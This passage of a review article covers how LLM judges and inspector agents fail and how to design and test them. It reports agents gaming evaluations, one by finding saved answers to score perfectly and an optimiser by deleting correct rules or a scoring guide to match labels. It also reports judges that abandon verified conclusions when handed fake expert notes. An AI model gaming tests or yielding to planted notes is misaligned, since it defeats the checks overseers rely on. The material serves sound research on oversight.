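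The simplest judge said that the answer looked wrong and gave no reason. This lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 96.5% to 76.0%. A judge that also invented evidence lowered it to 54.6%. The reasoning model o4-mini was much more resistant. These are the results for the judge that objected to everything and invented evidence:

| Questions | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after | o4-mini, before | o4-mini, after |
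|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 96.5% | 54.6% | 97.6% | 95.4% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 87.1% | 39.8% | 91.3% | 88.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 44.1% | 33.9% | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 34.4% | 24.0% | 20.3% | 19.4% |

The criticism also led to some corrected answers, but few answers were wrong to begin with. On 1,000 ARC-Challenge questions, GPT-4o would initially get about 35 wrong. At the measured rates, the judge with invented evidence would lead it to correct about 20 of those, but also to change about 440 of its 965 correct answers to wrong ones.

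Criticism from a more capable model lowered accuracy more. Qwen2.5-32B answered 95.3% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly on its own, 68.0% after criticism from the same model and 60.4% after criticism from the stronger GPT-4.1. An inspector chosen because it catches more errors may therefore also be harder for other agents to contradict.

Genuine sources can also mislead. Ming and colleagues collected questions for which a search agent had repeatedly found web pages supporting an answer other than the reference one. One question was which product can be made from petroleum. The reference answer is plastic bottles, but the judge could cite pages about a petroleum product used to make aluminium for cans. Most models lost more than half their accuracy on these questions, although o4-mini did not. Some questions may have more than one defensible answer, so not every change was clearly a mistake.

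These judges had instructions to criticise or mislead, which makes them much worse than an ordinary inspector that sometimes raises false alarms. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, but Mao and colleagues still found the problem in newer coding agents.

### Judges swayed by a note

A judge that can run code or query a database should be harder to mislead, because it can check the work itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four such judges on about 980 completed agent tasks, including database changes, file management, web research and software fixes. After each judge gave its verdict, the researchers added a note contradicting it and had the judge examine the same work again.

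A casual remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work overturned 8% of the correct verdicts, or 11% when every combination of judge and task set counts equally. A confident note in the name of an expert overturned 26%, or 31% on the second measure. This table gives the effect of the expert's note on each judge's overall accuracy:

| Judge | No note | Note only where the judge was right | Note in every case |
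|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without a note and the least accurate with one. A developer who tests inspectors only without notes could therefore pick the one that is easiest to sway.

In about 70% of their harmful changes, the two Claude judges ran the checks, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. In one case, one judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached a new database, but still failed the run because an expert had supposedly found it unsuccessful. Telling a judge to investigate more may not help, because the Claude judges changed correct verdicts slightly more often in longer investigations, though harder tasks could explain both the length and the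 changes.

The same experiment gives some evidence that a mistaken approval makes later reviewers less careful. False notes that claimed to come from an expert and said the work was complete overturned 5% to 36% of correct rejections, depending on the task set. In a related test, a note attributed to another language model had about half the effect of an expert's, so an inspector agent's approval may carry less weight. False reports of failure were more persuasive than false approvals on four of the five task sets, so a misled judge is often more likely to reject good work than to pass bad work.

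Brown and colleagues tried four defences with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Defence | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist with evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass to review rejections | 16% | 29% |

The instruction not to defer prevented the most harm but also removed more than half of the helpful corrections. It saved 13 of every 100 correct verdicts and lost 18 corrections in every 100 wrong ones, so at these rates it improves accuracy only if the judge is right more than 58% of the time without a note. The lost corrections may matter less than they appear to in the table, because across all four judges only about a third of the corrections came from a new check, and many of the others came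 from deferring to a note that happened to be right. However, the instruction may work less well against other misleading material, because the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

### The case for a central inspector

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) argues for putting inspection in a separate layer. An ordinary agent sees only its own part of a conversation, so it can't detect several agents working together to mislead the rest. Making every agent responsible for its own security also takes more resources and gives uneven protection. Sentinel Agents can see the whole conversation, protect every participant equally, and be updated without changing the other agents. They report to a Coordinator, which sets the rules and can isolate an agent that misbehaves.

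Cuadron and Gupta also advise developers to let whoever verifies the work see more of the results. They recommend sending the verdict directly to the agents that did the work, as well as to the agent that delegated it.

The main objection to a central inspector is that every agent relies on it. Agents with the same protection share its gaps, and a mistaken rule from the Coordinator affects them all. Gosmar and Dahl themselves warn that a Sentinel through which all messages must pass can become a bottleneck or a single point of failure. They also describe a Sentinel that only receives copies of messages, which can't hold up the conversation if it breaks but also can't stop a harmful message before delivery.

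The Sentinel tests provide little evidence about the advantage of seeing everything, because almost all the messages in the main test stood alone and no test included agents working together. On 1,000 invented messages, half of them attacks, a Sentinel running on Gemma 4 12B caught 84% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate of 11%. It caught all 180 easy attacks but only 93 of the 135 hard ones. It also caught 68 of the 100 messages that contained false or unsupported claims or prompts meant to produce them. In a small separate test on longer conversations, a simple check for suspicious patterns detected 40 of 50 hostile conversations but also flagged 25 of 50 harmless ones. In all 25, someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question.

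### A committee that could not approve anything

Central inspectors can also fail without anyone noticing. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searches for a proof of an open problem about error-correcting codes. When an agent claims to have a proof, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro must all review and approve it.

In 10 of the 12 reviews, the Claude verifier produced no usable verdict because of unreadable output or a connection error. The software recorded each failure as a rejection, so even a correct proof could not have passed. The runs finished normally, and their results looked just like unanimous rejections. Xu and colleagues recommend recording a missing verdict separately and alerting the operator.

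Requiring unanimity lets one broken inspector stop everything, but it also protects against one overly generous inspector. Gemini approved three attempts that claimed to solve the problem, but GPT rejected them. If Gemini had been the only inspector, the system would have announced all three as solutions. No expert checked the proofs, but Xu and colleagues report no progress on the problem.

The reviewers' comments also added unreliable results to the library of mathematical results that the system saved for later agents to reuse. Of the 93 results saved, 24 came from criticisms of rejected proofs. A reviewer might calculate a value only to show that a proof was inconsistent, and the system would then store that value as established. The library gave later agents at least one such result in 174 of its 1,469 answers. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether this led to mistakes, but they suggest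 labelling these results with the argument they came from or not saving them.

### Why more inspectors of the same kind stop helping

Adding inspectors can make a pipeline less dependent on any one of them if they make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of errors and their mistakes are independent, two inspectors will both miss only 1%, and three will all miss 0.1%. Inspectors with the same backbone model, tools or information often make the same mistakes, so their combined miss rate is often higher.

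Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe this with a common-shock model, which they adapt from reliability engineering. Let γ be the probability that an error falls into a blind spot that all the inspectors share. Let q be the probability that one inspector misses any other error, and k the number of inspectors. An error in the shared blind spot always escapes. Any other error escapes only if all k inspectors happen to miss it, which has a probability of q multiplied by itself k times. The total is

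share of errors that escape = γ + (1 − γ) × qᵏ.

With γ = 4.6% and q = 5.7%, one inspector misses about 10% of errors. A second inspector reduces this to

0.046 + 0.954 × 0.057² = 0.049, or 4.9%.

A third reduces it to 4.6%, and no further inspector can bring it lower. The table compares this case with independent inspectors and with a larger shared blind spot, always assuming that one inspector alone misses 10%:

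| Inspectors | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spot of 4.6% | Shared blind spot of 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| 9 | Almost 0% | 4.6% | 9.0% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander use 9% for an inspector that shares the agent's model and tools. Such an inspector catches 90% of errors overall, but only about 10% of those the agent missed, because most of those fall in the blind spot the two share. The 4.6% comes from a study in which nine language-model judges from seven model families together provided only about two independent votes.

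The 9% is an assumption, and the 4.6% is only an upper limit. The data on the nine judges fit equally well with a model in which some errors are harder to catch than others but none is impossible to catch. In that model, three inspectors miss 3.2% of errors and nine miss 0.9%, so adding inspectors keeps helping, though far less than if their mistakes were independent.

The formula also leaves out false alarms, which extra inspectors can add. When Gosmar and Dahl added fixed text-matching rules to the Gemma Sentinel, the rules caught no further attacks and raised 27 new false alarms. With the more cautious Qwen3 8B, the rules and the check for suspicious patterns caught 59 more attacks but raised 47 new false alarms.

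### Fixed checks and limited powers

Another reply to the problem is to give the inspector less authority. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes PROCTOR, a system that repeatedly revises other agents' instructions to improve their results. It divides the work so that no agent can make a bad change alone:

1. A critic explains why some test cases failed, and an optimiser drafts a change to the instructions.
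2. An ordinary program checks the draft against fixed rules, for example that the change is small and that the software can still read the instructions.
3. An auditor, which is a language model, accepts or rejects the draft. It can't approve a draft that has failed the fixed checks.
4. A coordinating agent, the only one with tools, applies the change and reruns the tests. If the score falls, it sends the change back for repair and eventually restores the old instructions.

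In about 50 rounds, the fixed checks and reruns led to 13 rejections or reversals. Six followed a fall in the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi reports no comparison without the checks, so we can't tell how much harm they prevented. At least one of the 13 is also doubtful. The optimiser had replaced a judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder, and Wahi says elsewhere that an early version of the system accepted this change and only a person noticed the problem.

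The placeholder case also shows that fixed checks can be wrong. Without a scoring guide, the judge gave replies that the software couldn't read, so the software entered 3 out of 5 for everything. By chance, these placeholder scores were closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores, and a fixed rule picked the broken version as the best. In another case, a program had wrongly labelled faulty contracts as acceptable, and the optimiser deleted correct tax rules to match those labels.

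A fixed check that can only reject work also cannot restore good work that an inspector has wrongly rejected. Some judgements have no fixed rule. For instance, Wahi found no mechanical way to decide which of two contract problems is more serious.

There is less evidence for limiting the inspector's powers. Wahi didn't isolate the effect of dividing the roles from that of the other safeguards, and Gosmar and Dahl didn't test whether it helps to let Sentinels detect problems while a Coordinator decides what to do. Mao and colleagues came closest, testing a gate on destructive actions, but only against false accusations.

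### Testing the inspector

Developers can also test inspectors regularly with known errors and correct work, just as they would to detect an inspector that approves everything. A single valid proof of an easier problem would probably have revealed that Xu and colleagues' committee could not approve anything. Developers can also repeat some cases with a misleading note, as Brown and colleagues did, to measure how easily the note sways an inspector.

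Wahi suggests adding a case that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score becomes a warning. The idea came by accident from an agent that scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract questions, although one question had an absurd reference answer. The agent had found the saved answers, and it scored 68% without access to them. This test catches leaked answers but not an inspector's blind spots. To measure those, developers need at least three inspectors to check the same errors, because they can't use results from pairs to distinguish errors that escape everyone from errors that are hard to catch.
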